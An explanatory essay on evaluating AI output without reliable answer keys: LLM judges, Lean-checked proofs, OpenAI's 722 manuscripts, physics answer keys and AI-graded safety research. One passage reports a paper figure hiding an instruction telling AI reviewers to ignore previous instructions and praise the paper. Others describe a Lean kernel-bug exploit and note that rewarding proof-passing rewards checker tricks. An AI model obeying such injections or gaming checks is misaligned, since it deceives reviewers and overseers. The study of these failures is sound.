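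The method needs a confidence score that correlates with accuracy, and the judges' own probabilities were far too high. When the researchers took GPT-4's probabilities at face value and kept every verdict above 0.85, they met the target in one of 1,000 splits. They got better confidence scores by showing the judge a few past decisions from each of several annotators, asking it to predict each annotator's choice, and averaging the predictions. Confidence is low when the predicted choices differ.

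The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 90%, the judge will agree with the majority of people on the target share of the verdicts it keeps. To meet the target, the judges kept only 63% of the Chatbot Arena cases. The guarantee also covers only agreement, not truth. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks who "Nicola Tesla" is. One answer reads "A great electrical engineer", and the other is a paragraph that calls Tesla "she". The judge and all the annotators preferred the paragraph, so the verdict counts as a success.

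The promise's main assumption is that later cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues departed from this by calibrating on answers from one group of models and testing on answers from another. The method still met its 85% target in 91% of splits, though coverage fell from 63% to 55%. That is encouraging, but they divided the models at random, so the second group was no stronger on average than the first, and the questions all came from visitors to the same site.

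In an invented example of a larger change, a judge agrees with people on 95% of familiar cases and 60% of new ones. In the calibration set 5% of the cases are new, so overall agreement is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 93%. A year later half of the cases are new, and the same judge's overall agreement is about 78%. Agreement falls below a 90% target once more than one in seven cases is new.

The calibration set would have had too few new cases to show clearly how well the judge handled them. Only 25 of its 500 cases would have been new, and if the judge agreed with people on 15 of those, its true rate of agreement on new cases could be anywhere from about 40% to 77%.

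If the judge escalated every new case, agreement on the rest would stay at 95%, but its reviewers would have ten times as many files to read. If it were as confident about new cases as about familiar ones, the reviewers would see no change and the guarantee would fail without anyone noticing. Jung and colleagues have evidence that judges tend to be less confident where people disagree. An average of 82% of annotators shared the majority view on the cases their judges passed over, compared with 90% on the cases the judges kept. This helps with disputed cases, but it doesn't show that a judge will be less confident about a kind of case that is new to it.

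### How many human labels a judge can save

When people need only an average, such as how often a new model answers correctly, and not the individual verdicts, they can use the judge more safely. The judge grades every answer, people grade a random sample of them, and the average difference between the two sets of grades on that sample is used to correct the judge's overall score. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The corrected score is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the answers people grade come from the new model and not an old one. However, an outdated judge may not save much work.

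*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a model is better than its judge, using the judge can cut the number of human labels needed by at most half. The theorem applies to pass-or-fail scores on randomly chosen cases, and to correction methods that are right on average. It assumes that the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model passes. If 1,000 labels were needed without the judge, at least 500 are needed with it, even if it grades a million cases.

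How far a judge reduces the number of human labels needed depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best possible method reduces that number from n to n(1 − ρ²). The theorem follows because ρ² cannot exceed one half under its condition, so at least n/2 labels are still needed.

To see roughly why, suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 answers right and a judge agrees with people on 90% of them. The model and the judge have each made 100 mistakes. At best, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers and raises 100 false alarms, so half of its flags are wrong. Then ρ² is 0.44, and about 560 labels are enough where 1,000 would be needed without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and raises 50 false alarms, ρ² is 0.20 and about 800 labels are needed. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with people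 90% of the time, but it would save no labels. In each case the judge makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find, so its verdicts are too unreliable to replace most of the labels.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with pass-or-fail scores, real judges could have saved less than half of the labels on multiple-choice questions and on MT-Bench, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. The theorem's limit on savings rises as the judge improves. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the standard correction method could in principle save up to three-quarters of the labels. So the theorem still allows larger savings on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and for cheap models that a better model can grade.

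Using the judge without any human labels is worse. A judge with 85% agreement can put a model's average up to 15 points too high or too low, and the error can differ from model to model, so without further information its ranking is certain only for models more than 30 points apart. The best models tend to be underrated the most. Suppose several models each get every yes/no question right that the judge does, plus some others. If the judge's answers are used as the key, each additional right answer counts as a mistake, and the judge ranks the models in exactly the reverse order. In a real case that fit these assumptions less exactly, Llama 3 70B answered 79% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, but using it as the judge badly scrambled the order of the ten leading models.

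*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) saves more labelling by testing only whether an update has made a model worse. When the old and new versions give the same result, there is nothing to compare, so people label only the cases where the results differ. A judge may help choose which of these to label first. An out-of-date judge wastes some labelling effort, but the statistical guarantee still holds because every disputed case keeps a minimum chance of selection.

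### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

The factor-of-two limit applies to methods that are right on average. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) give up that requirement to get steadier estimates. They describe the judge by the share of real failures it flags and the share of good answers it flags by mistake. From the labelled cases, they calculate a range for each rate that contains it with 75% probability. They then find the failure rate that best fits all the data, labelled and unlabelled, while keeping the judge's two rates inside their ranges. With few labels, this keeps the estimate away from implausible values.

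The method improved modestly on existing ones, reducing the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when the researchers also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. Because this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 40% more labels. The tests also favoured the judge, which was much larger than the model it graded. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B judged Alpaca 7B.

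Their mathematics shows that the factor-of-two limit arises because the designer has to learn the judge's error rates from the same few human labels. If the designer knew the judge's two rates exactly, the limit would disappear, and every unlabelled case would be worth ρ² of a human label. In the earlier example ρ² is 0.44, so about 2,300 verdicts from the judge could replace 1,000 labels.

Using error rates from an earlier check can bias the estimate of a newer model's failure rate. Suppose that on an older model's answers the judge flagged 90% of failures and 5% of good answers. On a newer model's answers it flags 90% of failures and 8% of good answers, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. If the new model fails 5% of the time, the judge flags 12.1% of its answers. Correcting that with the old rates gives (12.1 − 5) / (90 − 5), a failure rate of 8.4%. More verdicts from the judge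 would make this estimate look more precise without making it right. Shen and colleagues prove that such bias persists however much data there is, and that when failures are rare it comes mostly from misjudging the false-alarm rate, the share of good answers flagged. They avoid the problem by assuming that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same model, and they leave carrying error rates over from one task to another for future work.

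### Adding more judges

Automated judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a panel of them can improve on a single judge. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time, and panels would be a cheap substitute for people on new cases.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether judges of different designs make independent errors, as one might expect. They compared TypeSafe's Jev, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning, with three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The test used 5,003 judgements from nine collections that people had already marked. On the 84 cases where Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts,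 or 96%, when independent errors would have produced about 50%. More expensive models from the same three vendors did so in 95%. Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, did so in 87%, against an expected 48%.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings. Of the 72 confident errors on cases with several human raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed. But if the judges all agree with the same minority of raters, a panel of judges still can't represent the raters as a group.

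Shared errors also make escalation from one judge to another less useful. The first judge's confident verdicts stand, and the second judge would have repeated its confident mistakes more often than its doubtful ones. On most of the nine collections, starting with Jev and passing its doubtful cases to an LLM judge cut the cost by more than half. But with the cheaper LLM judges as back-up, this never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. On one collection, essays by language learners, Jev's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, so no threshold could have helped. Majority votes did no better than the most accurate judge.

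Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how much a model's errors overlap when it votes several times. On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges, repeated votes by models in the Qwen3 family had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, five such votes are worth about 1.04 independent ones. For the MiniMax family, the correlations were around 0.7, which makes five votes worth about 1.3 independent ones. Panels that mixed different families also fell short of what they would achieve if their errors were independent.

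### Checks without human labels

Some designers have no human labels. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for this situation and try it on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They check each judge for missing or impossible scores, compare local judges with two commercial ones, test whether any judge favours models from its own family, and see whether the choice of judge alters which coach wins. They have not yet carried out the sixth and last stage, in which experts grade responses without seeing the judges' scores.

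The earlier stages did find faults. Some of one coach's responses had been cut off before the end, which the raw scores didn't show, and one commercial judge reported invented facts that no other judge detected. Two of the three local judges passed the comparison with the commercial ones on six of seven measures. Passing means only that the data showed no clear difference between how well the local judge agreed with the commercial judges and how well the commercial judges agreed with each other. This is easier to achieve with less data, and DeShong and colleagues say that it doesn't prove equivalence.

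A screen of this kind can reject a broken judge with little effort, but it can't show that a judge is right. Given Rao and Callison-Burch's results, agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right, and it is weakest where they make the same errors. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. The judge that reported the invented facts may have been wrong, or it may have caught errors the others missed, and there is no way to tell which without a dental hygienist.

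A model can also supply the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a suite of 54 directories of code for testing judges of code quality. Experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on the experts' scores labelled the other 39. Agreement on this suite is therefore mostly agreement with a model, which the paper calls "a real weakness". If a judge matched 37 of the 39 model-made labels and 9 of the 15 expert ones, for example, its overall agreement would be 85%, but its agreement with experts would be only 60%. If the judge makes the same error as the labelling model, that counts as agreement, and in this study every agent and judge came from a single model family. Reporting the results for the 15 separately would be easy, although 15 cases are too few to support firm conclusions.

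### Who notices that a check has expired

A check can also become outdated when the judge changes. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that a new judge model would probably shift single scores more than pairwise preferences. Yang and colleagues kept the answers the same and replaced the judge. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%. But on PandaLM, another test set, the largest Qwen3 judge scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. Upgrades between four MiniMax releases made no statistically reliable difference on any of the three sets of pairwise comparisons. When an evaluated model's score changes under a new judge, the score alone doesn't show whether the judge is more accurate or just has different biases. The latest MiniMax judge still changed 15% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the two answers swapped places.

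The judge may change without its users choosing to change it. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that most of their requests named a model but no fixed version, so the same request could return a different verdict later. Confidence thresholds are especially unreliable after such a change, because they were set on the old judge's scale.

The data curator, the designer and the deployer can each see part of the problem. The curator knows when people labelled the sample, what kinds of case it contained and whether a model wrote some of the labels. The designer knows which version of the judge was tested and how the threshold was set. Only the deployer sees the cases that arrive each day. A deployer who buys a finished judge may know how often it agreed with people, but not who those people were, which cases they labelled or in what year.

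The deployer should have the main duty to notice when the cases change, because nobody else can see it happen. But the deployer can't reasonably do this without a record from the other two of what the check covered, and a designer who replaces the judge without saying so should answer for the verdicts that follow. The affected party is in the worst position to notice a problem. An unusually good new model may get a low score because its answers are too advanced for the judge to evaluate, and its developer can't tell that score from one given to a bad model.

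Some warning signs need no extra labelling. A rising share of escalated cases, or answers from models that were not in the sample, suggests that the cases have changed. A steady share is only weak evidence that the judge is still reliable, since it may be confidently wrong. The dependable test is to keep labelling a few randomly chosen cases, including ones the judge was sure about. In the invented example, 50 a month would probably be enough. People would overrule the judge on three or four of the 50 at 93% agreement, and on about eleven at 78%.

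## Proofs and physics calculations without a reliable answer key

Labelling fifty cases a month is a good check on a judge if someone can supply the labels. When a model writes a proof for a conjecture that has been open for sixty years, no reference solution exists, and the few people who can follow the argument may need months to read it. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of this kind on 6 October 2026.

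### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes consequences or alternative proofs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough but did not release the prompts.

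About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a 2026 Xena blog post by Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London. OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that results without Lean code might contain mistakes.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting one outdated citation.

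Accounts differ on who found the error. OpenAI says an internal audit did, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Scientific American credited experts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Both could be true if the experts worked for OpenAI or wrote to it. The difference matters for the manuscripts nobody has read closely, because an audit can be extended to all of them, while outside experts read only what interests them.

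Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low count, and it hadn't risen when Buzzard wrote five weeks later. But it understates the errors, because OpenAI withdraws only what it can't repair. Infobae mentions other papers that needed correcting because faults invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

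Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help readers estimate how many of its apparent successes are false. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the model correctly solves 400 of 4,000 problems, and that for 1% of the other 3,600 it writes a false proof that passes the next check. Then 36 of the 436 apparent successes, or about 8%, are false. The share is this high, even though only 1% of failures pass the check, because the model fails on nine times as many problems as it solves. Readers can't estimate the share from the successes alone, because they also need to know how often the model writes a convincing false proof.

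### How a proof checker reaches a verdict

Human referees have struggled with long proofs before. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and said they were 99% certain of it. Hales then worked from 2003 to 2014 on a version that a computer could check.

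Lean does this kind of checking without learning from earlier verdicts. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, an author first needs definitions. A natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, so 2 is the successor of the successor of zero. Two rules define addition: n + 0 is n, and n plus the successor of m is the successor of n + m. In principle, the checker applies the second rule twice and the first rule once, which turns 2 + 2 into zero with the successor applied four times. The number 4 is defined the same way, so the two sides match and the proof passes. If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the right side would have five successors instead of four, and no proof of it would pass.

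A research proof works the same way on a much larger scale. Its author, a person or a model, writes a formal statement and then a proof. One part of Lean translates the proof, including its shortcuts, into a minimal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, theorems it has already checked, or a few basic axioms. *The Math Is Haunted*, by overreacted, shows in a beginner's example that an author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Lean reports the gap and the theorem doesn't count as proved.

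The kernel's verdict therefore doesn't depend on whether a theorem resembles earlier ones. A sign error like the one that invalidated the three manuscripts would have left a step that didn't follow, and the two papers built on it would have failed as well. Length isn't much of an obstacle either. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof, found with the company's model Claude, runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that no human could read it. The non-profit that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared full confidence in it the next day.

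### What the checker leaves to people

Lean's kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. Buzzard lists the second question first among four to ask about any Lean proof.

His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean makes the same claim about all natural numbers a, b and c. This version is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. But it looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

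This mistake does little harm, because a false statement has no valid proof and somebody will eventually wonder why. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that no bank customer can become overdrawn, and writes deposits and withdrawals as natural numbers and states that deposits minus withdrawals is always at least 0. Lean will accept a short, valid proof. But the theorem holds even for a customer who has deposited 2 and withdrawn 3, so it doesn't rule out overdrafts.

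In that case a competent reader needs a few seconds to see the fault. Research statements can take far longer to check, because their terms need definitions, which need further definitions. Buzzard cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard mathematics library, which people have checked with care. The company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement it proves depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate of these definitions.

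He thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that its system proved it. That is a good argument that Axiom didn't make a mistake like the one about Fermat. The classification is a complete list, so a wrong definition of one group would probably make the list wrong and the theorem unprovable. The argument is weaker for mistakes like the one about the bank, since those make a proof easier to find.

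Sometimes the formal statement is fine but isn't the paper's main theorem. Buzzard says this is true of around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, or about one in eight. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive but which isn't the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it was, but a reader who sees a paper listed with Lean code may well assume that the code covers the result in the title.

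An announcement can also claim more than a proof establishes. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and described this as part of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the Lean code establishes only "weak existence", in which a limiting theory is shown to exist without its required properties, and that the official description of the problem excludes this. The post is hostile, but its complaint is precise. If it reads the code correctly, Lean was right to accept the proof, but the announcement was misleading in a way no proof checker could have caught.

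### Running the check, and cheating it

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process it from start to finish. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked him to look at 13 million lines of code, but his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, so it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, hardware that few referees have.

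The other two questions Xataka lists are whether the code proves exactly the statement it claims to prove and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The third is an old worry. On a forum for Lean users, Rute (2025) described a wish for single-file versions of open problems, so that anyone who announced a solution could be shown at once that the file didn't compile, altered the statement or assumed extra axioms. A tool called comparator now checks for altered statements.

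The fourth question arose in practice in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar, working with AI assistance, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no "sorry" and Lean accepted it, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers say they fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report that isolated it, in an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

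Separately written kernels are the usual protection, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, but they only partly helped here. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), the outside checker nanoda didn't have this bug but had a different one, a single file could have exploited both, and comparator would not have stopped the trick. A deliberate attack of this sort is rare, but rewarding a model for getting proofs past the checker also rewards it for finding such tricks, whether or not anyone intended it.

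The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did well on all four questions. Its statement uses a one-line definition that was already in the standard library and that Alpöge didn't write. Dozens of people compiled the code, comparator confirmed the statement, and every kernel accepted the proof, nanoda in 28 minutes. Sutherland, who ran the checks at MIT, put the chance of a problem at approximately zero. Most of the 722 manuscripts can't have this assurance yet. Buzzard stresses that nobody has run the tests for many of them, although he has no reason to think they would fail.

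### Model graders for proofs in ordinary prose

More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts had no Lean code, so people or LLM judges had to check them by reading. An LLM judge can read a proof in minutes and doesn't need a formal statement. But an open problem has no reference answer to compare the proof with, and nobody can write a marking scheme for it, because a marking scheme divides the credit among the steps of known solutions.

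Without a reference answer, the judges in *No Free Labels* did badly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Today's models can solve problems that most mathematicians can't, but a problem that no person has solved may well be beyond the judge too. If the judge did solve it, it may be grading its own argument or one from a closely related model, and may be too lenient.

In February 2026, OpenAI used a model to help check its proofs when it attempted First Proof, a set of unpublished research problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes a back-and-forth between the model that wrote the proofs and ChatGPT, which was used for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, people then chose the best of a few attempts. The company conceded that this process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation requires. It also said that correctness is hard to establish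 without expert review, so ChatGPT's approval could help screen the proofs before experts reviewed them but could not replace that review.

A judge that reads prose is also easier to fool than Lean's kernel, which was tricked through a rare bug. Retraction Watch reports that Nick Brown, who investigates suspect research, found an English sentence hidden in a figure of a biomechanics paper, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. It instructed any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and give a good review. The publisher has retracted the paper.

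An LLM judge's objections are probably more useful than its approval. A mathematician can check a reported sign error in a particular equation in minutes, but checking a verdict that a 60-page proof is correct means reading the 60 pages. A designer could therefore use the judge to search for errors, send every specific objection to a person, and give little weight to a report of no errors.

### When the answer key is wrong

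Physics calculations look safer, because the answer is often a number that somebody can work out in advance. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Five AI agents, each with web access and programming tools, attempted the problems.

The researchers considered using an LLM judge but decided against it. Many of the answers were formulas, and the same formula can be written in many ways. A judge could translate an agent's formula into standard notation for an algebra program to compare with the key, but the translation would be another source of error. The researchers instead revised the questions to ask for numbers. For example, one contributor had asked how fast axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid.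 The revised question gave the solid's properties and asked for the rate at two particular axion masses. An agent is unlikely to guess these numbers, and they can be compared with the key without any judgement.

The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 problems right. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they rechecked these with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer proved right in every such case.

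Its one remaining failure was a problem that no agent solved, which asks for an equation that produces a given curve. The researchers say the intended solution involves a play on the question's terms. An automated analysis after the final runs also found two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions, so the researchers widened the answer key to accept the agents' readings.

The experts' mistakes are understandable, since long calculations go wrong and an unpublished solution hasn't had referees or readers to check it. But they mean that when a model disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong. Suppose an expert gets 8% of such problems wrong, a model gets 2% wrong, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on nearly 10% of the problems, and the expert will be wrong in about four out of five of those. Grading against an uncorrected key would still count every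 disagreement as the model's error.

Faulty keys also make the differences between models look smaller. If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that is right on every question scores 90%, and one that is right on 42% scores about 38%. The gap between them shrinks from 58 points to about 52, and the better model appears to have reached a limit. Chandra and colleagues note that scores on other physics tests are lower than on theirs, even though the problems in theirs seem more advanced, and cite recent work suggesting that some of those tests are graded inaccurately.

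Because the review started from the answers marked wrong, it could only raise a model's score. It would miss any answer marked right because the model and the expert had made the same mistake. This can happen even when the answer is impossible to guess. One problem adapts a published calculation from five dimensions to four, and two of the agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. A tired expert might do the same, and the two agents' answers would then be marked right and a correct answer marked wrong.

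So it would be sensible to recheck a random sample of the answers marked right as well, and to have the expert redo the calculations without seeing the model's results. Agreement between agents also offers some reassurance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 missed only four problems, so it probably reached most of the corrected answers too.

Even a correct answer key checks only the final number. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of theoretical physics, points out that a matching number doesn't show that the derivation behind it is valid. The number may be enough for a physicist who needs one rate for one material, but someone who plans to build on the derivation still has to read it.

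### Who answered for the errors

OpenAI's position on its own responsibility changed between releases. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of an earlier set of results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. A mathematician who posts a paper normally vouches for the proof. The label "raw research data" on the October collection is a much weaker assurance, and OpenAI could not have had people read 722 papers to the usual standard before the release.

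OpenAI took responsibility for the errors that came to light. It withdrew the three papers within a day, attached a note to each explaining the gap, and promised to keep earlier versions public. It could also have avoided the problem fairly easily. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The three faulty papers would then have been held back, and perhaps nobody outside the company would have seen them.

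Much of the checking fell to mathematicians who had not agreed to do it. Buzzard looked at thirty papers in his field, found seven relevant to him, and noted that only one had been verified in Lean. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences, which will help people understand the results. It had also consulted an advisory group of mathematicians, which had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The group didn't endorse the findings, and it would be unfair to blame its members, or the volunteers, for an error that one of them missed.

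When Lean has checked a proof, the remaining responsibility is narrower and easier to assign. Whoever wrote the formal statement is still responsible for what it means, and whoever wrote the announcement is still responsible for any difference between it and the formal statement.

The experts who supplied TheoPhysEval's problems and answer key are named as co-authors of the paper, and they corrected their own solutions when challenged. The people who ran the test accept responsibility for its text and warn readers that they may have missed some ambiguities. But the solutions were challenged because Astra was right so often that its few apparent errors looked odd. DeepSeek's agent missed 23 of the 50 problems even with the corrected key. If it had been the only agent to get one of the faulty questions right, its answer would have been marked wrong along with about two dozen others, and probably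 nobody would have contacted the expert.

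## Safety research and safety tests graded by AI models

Chandra and colleagues could correct their answer key because every problem had a numerical answer that an expert could recalculate. Some questions in AI safety research can be checked in a similar way. A researcher who thinks a new training method will make a model less deceptive can train the model and count how often it deceives. But somebody first has to decide which of many ideas deserve months of work, and there is nothing to count at that stage. AI developers are trying out models for both choosing ideas and testing them. They also use models to read the transcripts of safety tests and decide whether another model misbehaved.

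### When a benchmark can settle it

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The agents proposed training methods and data for small open models, tested them and tried again. The agents also had to preserve most of each model's general ability, because a model could otherwise avoid deception by refusing every request.

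The agents reduced all ten failures. Anthropic, which ran the fellowship behind the study, says the best methods also worked on benchmarks withheld from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The study measured progress as the share of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while ideas from experienced researchers, 28 of whom contributed to the study, closed 20%. If a model starts at 60% honest answers, closing 85% of the gap takes it to 94%, and closing 20% takes it to 68%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents reached their figure by repeated testing, and the chart compares the average of their best ideas with the average human idea. People who could run the same experiments and keep the best result would presumably have done better. Still, where a benchmark scores ideas quickly, an agent can try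 many bad ideas, so it matters less whether it can recognise a good one in advance.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that extending this approach to all safety research could produce a convincing but false safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. This could happen if agents improved whatever the tests measure, because scores would rise while a problem that no test measures stayed as it was.

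### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge safety research before anyone has done it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One question was what research would help when a defence scores well on benchmarks but new attacks still get through after release.

Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged the proposals. Four of them read each set of three proposals, scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, for an hour per 15 proposals, and revised their scores.

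The first round of scores was nearly useless as a reference. When one researcher preferred a proposal to another, other researchers agreed 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement on preferences held with "strong" confidence was 68%. That figure compares each researcher only with people who had not been in the same conversation, so it can't be just the result of partners persuading each other. Averaging two partners' original scores did not improve agreement, which suggests that the conversation itself corrected some errors.

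Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs, and the "right" answer to each is that one researcher's preference. Other researchers' scores pointed the same way 77% of the time, which is the estimate of human performance. (It may be slightly flattering, because the filters were checked against agreement in the same data.)

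One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels in TASTE, and three supplied 79, so a model that does well on it is good at predicting the labels of a few particular people.

### How much 60% of 92 pairs tells us

The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top. The standard error of 60% on 92 pairs is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or about 5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. Fable 5 may therefore perform at about the level of chance or nearly as well as the experts.

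Fable 5's score is also less impressive because it was the best of 19. A model guessing on every pair would reach 60% about one time in 26, and if 19 models guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one would reach it. The models aren't independent, which lowers that chance, but the top score is still weak evidence of skill. Fable 5's rise from 48% to 60% as it was allowed more reasoning is better evidence, though it comes from the same 92 pairs.

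The interval should really be wider, because the pairs overlap. Four proposals appear ten times each, so a judge's opinion of those four affects 40 of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues also report results without them:

| | All 92 pairs | The 52 pairs without the four commonest proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other researchers | 77% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 40% |

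On the full set, the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is 17 points, probably too large to be chance. On the 52 pairs, the gap is 8 points, and the margin of error on Fable 5's score alone is about 13. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored higher on the full set than Anthropic's much newer Opus 5 (51%), but that lead depended on the same four proposals.

Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. By then AI models were proving conjectures that had been open for decades, so general ability evidently doesn't carry over to this task by itself. Random guessing would score anywhere from about 40% to 60%, so a score slightly under 50% may mean nothing. A score far below 50% would be informative, because a judge that reliably picks the proposals experts reject is responding to some feature of the proposals,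 and a designer could reverse its verdicts.

There is evidence of one such systematic difference. The researchers and the models were both told to ignore how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, but when two proposals answered the same question, the models often favoured the one that answered it more closely. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs from different questions and 31% of pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, or about three pairs out of 18.

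The models also made almost no use of novelty in their overall preferences, although they could apparently judge it. When asked only which proposal was more novel, the five models gave answers that correlated moderately with the researchers' overall preferences (0.36 to 0.51). The models' own overall preferences followed their judgments of which project was more important, and those judgments hardly correlated with the researchers' choices.

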